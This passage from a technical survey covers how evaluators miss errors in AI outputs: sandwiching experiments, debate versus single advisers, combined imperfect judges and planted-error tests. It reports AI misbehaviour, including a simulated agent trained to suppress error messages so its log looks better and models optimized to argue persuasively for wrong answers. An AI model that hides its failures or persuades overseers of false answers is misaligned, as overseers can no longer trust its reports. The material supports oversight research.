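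Egami and Shin note that the method makes no assumption about the errors in the proxy measure. It does require researchers to control which items receive a gold label, and it treats those labels as correct. If the adjudicators miss the same errors as the raters, the corrected estimate will miss them too.

### Why reviewing only disputed outputs misses errors

To save adjudicators' time, an evaluation might send them only the outputs on which raters disagree. Suppose two raters judge 1,000 outputs, 600 of them correct, and the adjudicators who review the disagreements never make mistakes. The table gives the counts early and late in optimization, with 600 outputs correct at both points.

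| Raters' decision | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs, early | Wrong outputs, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 540 | 200 | 280 |
| Split | 60 | 120 | 40 |
| Both reject | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Early on, the adjudicators review the 180 outputs on which the raters disagree, accept the 60 correct ones and reject the rest. Both raters approved another 740, so 800 of the 1,000 outputs pass. The pass rate is 80%, although true quality is 60%. Later, both raters approve 80 errors that would previously have split them. The pass rate rises to 88% while true quality stays at 60%, and disputes fall from 180 to 100, so the outputs look both better and clearer. The adjudicators judge every disputed output correctly, but they never see the errors that both raters approve.

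Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution. They compare a new test with an imperfect older one, use a third test on the samples where the two disagree, and change the older test's result if the third test contradicts it. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against discrepant resolution because it biases the results. Agreement between the two tests can rise after this revision but never fall, because nobody checks the samples where they agree, including those where both are wrong. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy from the disputed samples alone, and says that researchers must also check at least some of the samples where the tests agree.

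The practice continues. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, the reported agreement on positive samples rose to 95.3% after further investigation of 62 discrepant results. By contrast, in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, an independent laboratory retested the disputed samples without knowing the earlier results. The researchers reported the retests separately and left the main figures unchanged.

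The retina specialists also discussed only the photographs on which they had disagreed, so the 88.1% detection rate for their majority vote may be too high. If there were 100 true cases and all three specialists missed 10 of them, the consensus would include only the other 90. A majority vote that found 79 of those would appear to detect 88% of cases, although it had detected only 79%.

Adjudicators can still review disputed outputs more often than the rest if every output has a known chance of review and the analysis weights the verdicts accordingly. But this may not save work. In the early example, reviewing all 180 disputed outputs and a random 100 of the 740 that both raters approved gives a standard error of about 3.1 points, even if the outputs that both rejected need no checking. A simple random sample of 280 outputs gives about 2.5 points. Most of the uncertainty lies among the outputs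 that both raters approved, and the first design reviews only 100 of them.

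## Sandwiching experiments

Held-out judges with the same abilities and evidence as the raters can miss the same errors. A sandwiching experiment avoids this by having experts check the result, on a task where they clearly outperform both the raters and the model. The raters supervise the model using whatever help the experimenters want to test.

### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it into a research program. A sandwiching experiment involves non-experts, a model and experts. The non-experts understand the task but lack some of the knowledge or skill needed to do it or to judge the model's work. The model has most of that knowledge but does not reliably use it as people want. The experts can judge the work properly but take no part until the non-experts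 have finished, and the non-experts may not consult anything the experts have written.

Cotra's example is medical advice. People without medical training would try to get a language model to give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature. They might accept only advice the model repeats under many different prompts. Doctors would then check the answers, and if too many were bad, the researchers would change the method and start again. The researchers want a method that non-experts can apply correctly the first time, because no doctor could check the advice of a model that knew more than every doctor.

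Researchers create the gap between raters and experts in two ways. They can recruit raters who lack expertise, such as people without legal training for questions about contract law. Or they can use ordinary readers and limit their time or withhold the source text, so that an "expert" is anyone who has read the whole text without hurrying.

### Approval with and without assistance

To measure overoptimization, the design adds a second approval curve. One group of raters judges each policy's outputs without help, a second group judges them with help, and the experts' verdicts serve as the gold measure for both. The figures below are invented.

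| d | Experts accept | Unaided raters approve | Assisted raters approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% | 52% |
| 1 | 65% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 70% | 84% | 75% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 78% |

At d = 3, assistance cuts the gap between approval and quality from 25 points to 13. But assisted approval keeps rising after quality begins to fall, so a developer who relied on it would miss the peak in quality, as they would with unaided approval. For a developer to find the peak, assistance has to keep the gap from widening, which is harder than narrowing it.

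### Chatting with an unreliable model

Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind, in a simplified form. One task used MMLU exam questions on subjects the participants had no specialized knowledge of. The other used QuALITY reading questions with a five-minute limit, too short to read the story. Participants could question a 52-billion-parameter chatbot freely and could reset the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself. Each participant answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then a different 100 without it.

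| | Exam questions | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four participants' combined vote, alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Four participants' combined vote, with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Assisted participants outscored the model by about 10 points on both tasks. Individually, they scored 18 and 28 points higher than they did without assistance, and up to 36 points higher when the researchers combined their votes. With 100 questions, the assisted average has a standard error of 2 to 4 points, depending on how often participants made the same mistakes, so the lead over the model is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

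The averages leave out one of the five participants on each task. Without help, the one left out of the exam questions scored 84% and the one left out of the reading questions scored 89%, both well above the model. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because sandwiching requires raters who are worse than the model, but acknowledge that this makes it harder to see cases where assistance fails to help. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% on the exam questions and 57% on the reading questions.

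Two other simplifications limit what the experiment shows about overoptimization. An answer key replaced the experts, and participants saw the correct answer after each question. They seem to have learned little from this feedback, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work. More importantly, the model stayed fixed. It had earlier been trained with human feedback, but nobody optimized it against these participants, so the results cover only one level of optimization.

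Participants also became much more confident with the model's help. Their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%. The combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 exam questions, and 81% of those answers were correct, so the group gave about 16 of its 22 wrong answers at that level. On the reading questions, it gave about 11 of its 14 wrong answers at that level. Asking for more review whenever raters are unsure would have caught few of these errors.

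### Knowledge the participants already had

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, re-analyzed the conversations from this experiment. On the exam questions, longer conversations were associated with worse answers, though they might have led to better ones if questioning the chatbot had exposed its mistakes. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and a second set of data showed a larger difference in the same direction. The researchers suggest that participants often answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

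A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could go. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57%, as the participants did. If they accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right 65.6% of the time on those questions too, they will score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.656 = 80%.

That is more than the 75.4% they achieved, so the result does not require any skill at judging the model's answers. The assumption about the model is generous, because the model probably does worse on questions that people also find hard. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, which would explain the pattern without this strategy. On the reading questions, Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy. Participants there reported asking the model for quotations and checking them in the story,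 which is a way to verify its answers.

The explanation matters because raters using this strategy do not check answers to questions they know nothing about, so they approve every wrong one. Assistance would then help only while raters know things that the model does not, and training for approval would favor errors that raters do not know enough to catch.

### Questions where the raters know little

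Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with harder questions to see whether assistance would still help. In one, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave an answer, questioned a chatbot, and could then change their answer. The researchers had tested the chatbot beforehand and chosen the questions so that it answered exactly three of the four correctly.

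Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting the model's original answers would have given 75%. Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. In 20 of these cases, the chatbot had changed its position and argued for the correct answer. In 40, about a fifth of the 192, participants had drawn out contradictions or combined useful information from several replies.

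By these counts, participants failed to reject the model's wrong answers about 62% of the time and agreed with its correct answers about 82% of the time. With a difference of only 20 percentage points, their approval carried little information about whether the model was right. Their confidence did rise more for correct answers than for wrong ones. Starting from even odds, the average change would have raised it to 82% for a correct answer and 69% for a wrong one.

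Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both options. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the study found no significant overall benefit. In an unplanned analysis, these participants were clearly better on the questions the model had got wrong. This fits the idea that hearing the other side helps raters reject persuasive errors, though that idea still needs a planned test.

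The other experiment gave people more time and outside evidence. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged GPT-4's written answers to 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes per question on web research. Half of them also received suggested questions, written by GPT-4, to investigate when checking its answer. This group was right 73% of the time, the other group 74%, and GPT-4 itself 75%. Subject experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help, so the experiment tested a rather weak form of assistance.

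Searching for evidence made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. A careful search should, on average, move people away from a false answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence to confirmation bias, because participants who knew the model was usually right may have treated any supporting detail as proof of the whole answer. Paying some participants $15 per correct answer did not remove the effect.

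A separate group of ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. The group was too small to show that the answers did harm, but any measurement of approval requires raters to see the output, and seeing it may bias the research they do to check it.

### More persuasive advisers and debaters

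The experiments described so far kept the model fixed. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) varied how strongly models were optimized to persuade and measured judges' accuracy against known answers. The judges had to choose between two answers to a QuALITY question without seeing the story it was about. The models trying to persuade them had the full text and could include quotations, which a program marked as verified if they matched the text.

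Khan and colleagues compared two ways of using such models. In *consultancy*, a single adviser argues for an answer the experimenters assigned, which is correct half the time. In *debate*, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and attack each other's claims. Both lasted three rounds and gave the judge at most 900 words to read.

To make the arguments more persuasive, the researchers used best-of-n selection. The model wrote n versions of an argument, and another model that could not see the story picked one based only on its predicted chance of persuading the judge, without using the correct answer. At n = 16, the setting for the main comparison, the KL divergence is at most 1.8 nats per argument, or an optimization distance of about 1.4. In some versions of the experiment, a model also criticized and rewrote the arguments.

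In consultancy, this isolates the rater's error, because the share of correct answers always stays at 50%. With s and f now standing for the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts,

approval = (s + f)/2

accuracy = 1/2 + (s − f)/2.

As the researchers made the adviser more persuasive, approval rose and accuracy fell, because wrong advisers gained more than right ones. The researchers suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones. The fitted lines somewhat overstate the evidence because they include an added point at 100% approval and 50% accuracy. That point is true by definition, since a judge who accepts everything is right half the time, but it helps pull the lines down.

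In debate, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The researchers rated the persuasiveness of each of 20 debaters by how often it beat the others, then had copies of the same debater argue against each other on new questions. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of D points means winning with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). If arguing for the correct answer is worth 200 points, for example, the correct side wins 76% of the time. The advantage of arguing for the correct answer grew as the debaters became more persuasive.

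A debate between equals can't raise overall approval, because the judge accepts exactly one of the two answers. A trick that works equally well for both sides therefore gives neither an advantage, whereas in consultancy it raises approval directly. Debate helps if better debaters gain more when they are right than when they are wrong, as they did in these experiments.

Two problems make it risky to treat the debate result as an optimization curve. First, the debaters came from four different language models, and the choice of model predicted persuasiveness better than anything else, so the trend partly compares models of different ability. Second, the researchers used AI judges whenever they varied persuasiveness, and human judges saw only highly optimized arguments.

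Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% of the time after consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw only the question. In the terms used above, s − f was 0.76 for debate and 0.56 for consultancy. AI judges were right 76% of the time after debates and 54% after consultancy. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy. Among judgments made with at least 75% confidence, which were 65% of the total, accuracy after debates without questions was 94%. Low confidence was therefore a more useful sign of error here than in the chat experiments.

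### Human debaters

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had already compared debate with consultancy, using people as both debaters and judges. The judges could not see the story, and most of the debaters were members of New York University's debate team. The researchers also ran both methods with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters.

Human debates led to 84% accuracy and human consultancy to 74%. With GPT-4, debate led to 78% and consultancy to 80%. This resembles the pattern Khan and colleagues found, in which more skilled arguers raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. However, each difference between humans and GPT-4 was only about 6 points, roughly one standard error, and could easily be chance.

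The judges' errors in consultancy give stronger evidence. The last column below assumes that advisers argued for the right and wrong answers equally often.

| Adviser | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | about 44% |
| Skilled people | about 88% | 40% | about 64% |

The false approval rate tripled, a difference of about three standard errors. Judges' accuracy hardly changed because they also accepted more of the right answers, so a researcher who recorded only accuracy would have missed most of the change. Approval rose by 20 points although the advisers were right exactly as often as before, and a researcher who recorded only approval would have mistaken this for an improvement in the advisers.

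In about half of the mistaken consultancy judgments, the judge had failed to get a crucial piece of evidence from a dishonest adviser. In debate, an opponent can supply that evidence. The most common problem in debate, found in 46% of the mistaken judgments, was that the honest debater had not used the evidence in the story well. Michael and colleagues expect honest debaters to do this better as they become more skilled, but point out that dishonest debaters would improve too.

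### Training on non-experts' answers

More recent work trains a policy on feedback from non-experts and tracks a separate measure of quality. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, built a system for people who want a website but cannot write a professional specification. It breaks the project into small decisions, offers a few options for each, and uses the answers to decide what to ask next. Users can also say they don't care or don't know. The score is the share of requirements in a target document that the finished specification meets.

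When GPT-5 wrote the specification, the score was 0.67, compared with 0.50 after an ordinary conversation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 0.55 instead of 0.36, an improvement of 54%. An AI model with access to the target document played the non-expert, and another AI model did the scoring, so these results don't measure human supervision. One person also used the system on ten projects, and the score rose as that person answered more questions.

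The researchers then trained the model that asks the questions, rewarding it for getting fewer "don't care" replies from the simulated user. As the reward rose, the average score on the two parts of the specification used in training rose from 0.580 to 0.609. The average on the three other parts fell from 0.500 to 0.487 when Gemini wrote the document, but rose slightly when GPT-5 did. The differences are small, but they show why the score has to cover more than what users reacted to. A system can avoid "don't care" replies by skipping dull questions that a good specification needs to answer.

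Adding the AI judge's score to the reward produced better specifications, with an overall average of 0.559 instead of 0.536. But that score is a proxy for the expert's verdict, so once it is used in training, it is no longer held-out evidence of quality.

A version with human raters and a full curve would be feasible. For 250 outputs from each of five policies, three-minute unaided ratings would take about 63 hours. Adding a 20-minute assisted rating of each output would raise the total to about 480 hours, plus the experts' time. For comparison, Khan and colleagues' human judges worked for more than a thousand hours.

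### The cut-off at expert level

Suitable tasks lie in a narrow band of model ability. For the exam questions in 2022, model accuracy had to fall between about 57% and 90%, and the excluded participant shows that some people recruited as non-experts may already outperform the model. The upper limit is the more serious constraint because models keep improving while expert performance stays the same, and GPT-5.4 has already surpassed physicians on clinical questions.

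Optimization can also make a policy more accurate than the experts during an experiment. Suppose experts mark 100 answers by comparing them with their own, and the experts are wrong about 10 of the questions. A policy that gives the same answers as the experts gets 90 right, but all 100 pass. If it then learns the correct answers to the other 10 questions, its true quality rises to 100% while its pass rate falls to 90%. The pass rate starts to fall when the policy overtakes the experts, and a researcher could easily mistake this for overoptimization.

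The curve therefore has to stop somewhat below the experts' level. If quality is still rising there, the experiment can't show where it would peak. Fitting the best-of-n formula to the earlier points will still give an estimate of the peak, but no gold measure is available at that distance to check it. Even below the cut-off, experts are more accurate than the model only on average. If a model is right 66% of the time, experts are right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the model will be right and the experts wrong on about 7% of the questions.

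### Hidden text and missing knowledge

Hiding the source text from raters avoids part of this problem. The experimenters control the gap, so they can place raters below even a very capable model, and a patient reader with the text can still check most answers to questions about a short story. But Michael and colleagues' debaters considered 10% of the official answers completely debatable and another 3% probably or definitely wrong, which implies an accuracy ceiling of about 92.5% for any judge.

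Raters who lack a text may not behave like raters who lack knowledge. One verified quotation can settle a question for someone who hasn't seen the story, and judges in the human debates saw only 3.5% of the story on average. But someone who doesn't know contract law can read the whole contract and still not know what a clause implies. Judges also start with no opinion about an unfamiliar story, whereas people often have mistaken beliefs about medicine or law.

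Khan and colleagues say that without the verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out. In many real tasks, no program can confirm that a piece of evidence is genuine. The judges in the experiment were also as capable as the debaters except that they didn't have the text, but a future model may reason better than its raters as well as have more information.

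One way to compare the experiments is to calculate how much of the distance between unaided raters and experts the assistance covered:

share of gap closed = (assisted − unaided)/(expert − unaided).

| Experiment | What raters lacked | Unaided | Assisted | Expert | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | Knowledge | 57% | 75% | 90% | 55% |
| Recchia and colleagues, chatbot | Knowledge | 55% | 71% | 100% | 36% |
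| Bowman and colleagues, reading | Time | 49% | 77% | 94% | 63% |
| Michael and colleagues, human consultancy | Text | 50% | 74% | 92.5% | 56% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debate | Text | 50% | 84% | 92.5% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | Text | 60% | 78% | 89–100% | 45–62% |
| Khan and colleagues, debate | Text | 60% | 88% | 89–100% | 70–97% |

(The expert figure for Recchia and colleagues treats the expert-checked answers as always right, and the unaided figure for Michael and colleagues is chance.)

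The highest shares of the gap closed come from hidden-text experiments that used debate. With a single adviser, raters who lacked the text closed about as much of the gap as those who lacked knowledge, so debate may explain more of the difference than the kind of gap does. The comparison is unfair, though, because the single advisers argued for a wrong answer half the time, while the chatbots were usually meant to help. Testing debate and consultancy on questions of law or medicine, with raters who can read everything but lack the training, would separate the two explanations.

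### Extrapolating from weaker raters

Once a model is better than every expert, researchers would have no answer key and would have to rely on what they had learned from weaker raters and models. But experts supervising a superhuman model might not succeed and fail in the same ways as novices supervising today's models.

Bowman and colleagues give the main argument for sandwiching experiments. If non-experts using an oversight method could repeatedly get reliable work out of models on the first attempt, without correction from experts, and this held across many tasks and increasingly capable models, that would be evidence that the method works whenever the model knows more than its supervisors. A method like debate uses no special knowledge of medicine or law, so there is no obvious reason for it to stop working when a model reaches the level of the best doctor or lawyer.

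Researchers could strengthen this argument by using raters at several skill levels. Novices, students and practitioners could judge the same series of policies, and the researchers could plot each group's false approval rate against how far the policy's skill exceeded the group's. If the results for all three groups fell on one line, the size of the skill gap would seem to matter more than the raters' absolute skill, and researchers could use the line to forecast how often experts would wrongly approve a stronger model's work.

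One objection to sandwiching experiments is that they count only errors that an expert or an answer key can recognize. A superhuman model may make kinds of errors that no human can recognize, and the experiments would provide no data on those.

The reasons for raters' success may also disappear as models improve. Raters who use their own knowledge where they can and otherwise trust the model will benefit less from doing so as the model learns what they know. Many of the successful participants in Recchia and colleagues' study had caught the chatbot contradicting itself. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that was wrong but consistent, or one that was good at deceiving people.

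In Michael and colleagues' experiments, judges accepted 13% of a dishonest adviser's wrong answers when the adviser was GPT-4 and 40% when it was a skilled human, although the stories, the rules and the type of judge were the same. A forecast for skilled human advisers based on the GPT-4 consultancies would therefore have been far too low.

Extrapolation is more credible for comparing methods than for predicting error rates. Two studies found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the arguers were skilled, but false approval varied greatly with who was arguing. Researchers can test a forecast within the usable range by fitting it to results from novices and students, then predicting the practitioners' false approval rate before measuring it. They can also fit the forecast without the most persuasive version of the policy, then predict how often that version will mislead each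 group.

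## Errors that all four measures can miss

A gold measure can catch only errors that leave a trace in the material it covers. If experts read the same incomplete record as the raters, both groups will miss any failure the record leaves out, however long the experts spend reading. Researchers have tried to find such errors, or at least estimate how common they are, by combining several imperfect measures, planting known errors, waiting for outcomes and looking for contradictions.

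### Judges who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when people judge a policy without seeing everything it does. For example, an AI agent may run thousands of commands on a computer while the person judging it reads only a log.

In their model, every course of events has a true value. The judge sees only an observation, such as the log, and considers which courses of events could have produced it. The judge's score is the average value of those courses, weighted by how likely each one seems. A reward model trained on enough of these judgments learns this *apparent value* instead of the true value, and training then maximizes the policy's apparent value.

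The judge overestimates some events and underestimates others. Averaged over everything the policy does,

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation.

The policy with the highest apparent value may differ from the policy with the highest true value. If neither is best by the other's standard, the first has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the second, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. It must therefore cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation *deceptive inflation*. They call the decrease in underestimation *overjustification*, because the policy gives up true value to make its good work more visible.

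When each output is either correct or wrong, overestimation is the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, and underestimation is the share that are correct but rejected. If approval rises but correctness does not, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments, raters must be approving more wrong outputs or rejecting fewer correct ones.

An example from the paper shows how training can reward concealment. After installing a graphics driver, an agent can stop, try to install CUDA (a software package that needs the driver) with normal logging, or try to install it with error messages suppressed. When the log mentions only the driver, the judge thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there and that it hid a failed CUDA installation.

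| What happens after the driver is installed | What the log mentions | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | Driver only | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA installs successfully | Driver and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error visible | Driver and error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error suppressed | Driver only | −5 | −2 |

Suppose the installation works half the time. With normal logging, the true and apparent values both average 3.5. Suppressing errors raises the apparent value to 4.5 and lowers the true value to 3.0. When Lang and colleagues ran a simulation with these settings, the trained policy suppressed its errors.

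A more suspicious judge removes this incentive but can create an incentive for overjustification. If the judge thinks a silent log means a hidden failure 90% of the time, a silent log appears to be worth −4.4, which is worse than a visible failure. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the agent should stop, which is worth 1. But stopping also produces a silent log, so training favors an attempt with normal logging, which is worth −2.5 on average.

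An expert panel that reads the same log has the same problem. An agent that stops and an agent that hides a failure produce identical logs, so the panel must give both the same score. If the panel shares the raters' beliefs, it will report that quality rose from 3.5 to 4.5 when it fell to 3.0. A more suspicious panel would correctly rank the two ways of attempting the installation but would undervalue an agent that sensibly stopped. To tell the cases apart, someone has to check something outside the log, such as whether CUDA runs on the computer.

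Lang and colleagues note that an ideally rational judge who knew exactly how the policy behaved would estimate its average value correctly, because the judge would expect hidden failures at the rate they actually occur. Evaluators rarely have that knowledge about an optimized policy. Held-out adjudicators don't know which policy they are judging, and the experiment is meant partly to measure how often hidden failures occur.

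Researchers who know the judge's beliefs can also account for them in training. This produced the best policy in three of four simulated cases, though the researchers attribute one of the three to luck. It did not produce the best policy in the example above, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so people's judgments contain no information about how much they mind the suppression.

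The theorem assumes unlimited data and judges who choose sensibly given their beliefs, an assumption the researchers call optimistic. It also compares only the policies that are best by each standard. It doesn't predict how far a policy must move from its starting point before concealment begins, so it gives no values for α or β.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If no single measure is reliable, a researcher might combine several to estimate the truth. Dawid and Skene published the classic model for this in 1979. It treats the truth about each item as unknown and gives each measure its own error rates. Its main assumption is that, given an item's true value, the measures make errors independently of one another.

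A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose three judges are each equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs. If judge 1 is right with probability a₁, let c₁ = 2a₁ − 1, and define c₂ and c₃ in the same way. Judges 1 and 2 then agree with probability (1 + c₁c₂)/2. If judges 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66% of the time, and 2 and 3 agree 62% of the time, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Therefore

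c₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8,

and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. It does not require the right answer to a single item.

The full model lets each measure have its own acceptance rate for correct outputs, s, and its own false pass rate, f. Three yes-or-no measures produce eight possible patterns of verdicts, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. These are just enough to solve for the seven unknowns, which are the share of correct outputs and the two rates for each measure. The researcher must also assume that at least one measure accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones, because the equations work equally well with "correct" and "wrong" swapped.

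Errors are unlikely to be independent if some items are hard for everyone. Egami and Shin therefore relax the independence assumption in a method designed mainly for labels from AI models. It requires errors to be independent only among items with the same observed features, such as length, language or estimated difficulty. It also allows related errors within a group of measures, such as models from one company, as long as at least three groups have errors that are independent of one another.

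A simulation built so that the assumption held combined three imperfect labels to estimate how the tone of political advertisements differed between Facebook and television. The resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a majority vote.

The method was also tested on 1,412 online complaints to Chinese officials. Three language models judged whether each complaint accused local officials of wrongdoing, and nobody knew whether their errors were independent. The analysis then estimated how such accusations affected whether officials reported the complaint to their superiors. With expert labels, the estimated coefficient was −1.04. With one model's labels at a time, it ranged from −1.87 to −0.39, and with all three combined it was −0.84. Across repeated resampling, the combined method's 95% intervals contained the expert result 86% of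 the time. This was well above the best single model's 57% but short of the nominal 95%.

### How a shared blind spot defeats the method

The estimate can fail completely if all the measures miss the same errors. Suppose each measure accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of outputs with visible errors. No measure can detect a *hidden* error, so each also accepts 90% of the outputs that contain one. The table shows a hypothetical policy before and after optimization.

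| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 60% | 60% |
| Outputs with a visible error | 35% | 15% |
| Outputs with a hidden error | 5% | 25% |
| Quality estimated by the model | 65% | 85% |

Errors that all four measures miss produce the same pattern of verdicts as correct outputs, so the model counts both as correct. It estimates a gain of 20 points when true quality has not changed. Adding more outputs, or more measures that miss the same errors, would not change the estimate.

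Using observed features doesn't solve the problem either, because the method requires every measure to accept correct and wrong outputs at different rates for every combination of features. If hidden errors occurred only in very long answers, and all the errors in those answers were hidden, the researcher could analyze long answers separately, but the measures would accept correct and wrong ones equally often. Their verdicts on those answers would then contain no information about quality.

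Egami and Shin propose diagnostics that need no gold labels. Three yes-or-no measures leave nothing to test, because they supply seven numbers and the model has seven unknowns. Four measures supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns, leaving six restrictions to check. The researcher can also estimate the result from different sets of three or more measures and see whether the estimates agree. If they differ by more than chance allows, some assumption is wrong. Egami and Shin stress that agreement does not prove independence, and in the example above every set of measures would give 85%.

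A partial blind spot is easier to detect, but detecting it still takes a lot of data. Suppose 60% of outputs are correct, 20% have a visible error, and 20% have an error that each measure catches half the time. With three measures, the estimated quality is 69% instead of 60%. The same fit predicts that four measures would split two against two on 9% of outputs, but they would actually do so on 11%. Even a researcher who knows that all four are equally accurate needs more than 900 outputs from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the mismatch.

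Egami and Shin advise collecting at least a few gold labels when independence is in serious doubt. Optimization gives good reason for doubt because it favors errors that judges tend to miss. Their method can get more information from expert labels, but measuring an overoptimization curve still requires those labels. Some of their practical advice is useful for any panel, such as choosing measures that are likely to make different mistakes rather than just the most accurate ones.

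### Planted errors

An experimenter can measure more directly how often judges miss errors by planting known mistakes among the items under review and counting how many the judges catch. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items, reviewed in the same way, that the judges wrongly flag.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5, and deliberately changed some of its scores by at least two points. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten aspects of quality without help. They then saw the AI judge's scores and reasons, stated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers warned the participants that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them that some scores had been changed.

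The experts caught 44% of the planted errors by rating their agreement with the altered score at 1 or 2 out of 5. They gave equally low ratings to 10% of the AI scores that were close to the reference. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

The researchers altered the AI's scores, not the videos, so the 44% measures how well people notice a bad evaluation, which may differ from how well they notice a fault in the work itself. The figure may also be too high, because the researchers dropped 8 of their 34 planted errors, screening out cases that needed outside knowledge or on which the experts had no clear consensus.

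The study also found an error that the experts all missed at first. One biology video placed DNA replication in prophase I, a stage of meiosis, which is a type of cell division. Replication happens before division begins. In the first round, all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one admitted to not knowing enough to judge it. The AI judge flagged the mistake. If the researchers had relied on the experts' agreement, they would have had no reason to recheck the explanation.

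Planted flaws in the work itself can be even harder to find. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people wrote summaries containing a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and recorded what it was. Other labelers then looked for problems with no time limit. They found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they also saw eight AI-written critiques, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. Part of the gain could have come from labelers accepting whatever the AI suggested, but the people who wrote the flawed summaries considered about the same share of critiques valid with assistance (71%) as without it (73%).

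McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the method to code at OpenAI. Contractors added subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. They were asked to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the programs. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review, but AI critics caught far more of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular fields and the difficulty of some bugs.

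The AI critics also reported more problems that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic made fewer false claims than the critic alone and caught a similar number of bugs. Any measure based on planted errors needs to include the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every planted error.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Results from planted errors may not carry over to real ones, because the errors people plant may differ from those that optimization produces. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted bugs were quite different from the mistakes models naturally make. Contractors preferred the AI's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, but only 63% of the time on code with natural errors. This comparison is imperfect, because the critic had trained mostly on inserted bugs and the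 natural errors were ones that a person had already caught.

The difference can change the conclusion of an experiment. Take a panel that misses 56% of planted errors and rejects 10% of sound outputs, and suppose it accepts 80% of a policy's outputs. If it misses the policy's own errors at the same rate, true quality is

(0.80 − 0.56)/(0.90 − 0.56) = 71%.

If it actually misses 70% of the policy's errors, true quality is 50%.

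Optimization can widen this difference over time. Suppose experts catch 80% of careless mistakes and 20% of well-disguised ones, and the experimenter plants equal numbers of each. The experts will catch half of the planted errors at every stage of optimization. But if 90% of the optimized policy's own errors are well disguised, the experts will catch only 26% of the policy's errors. The steady catch rate on planted errors shows that the experts are as careful as before, but it doesn't reflect the rise in the share of real errors they miss.

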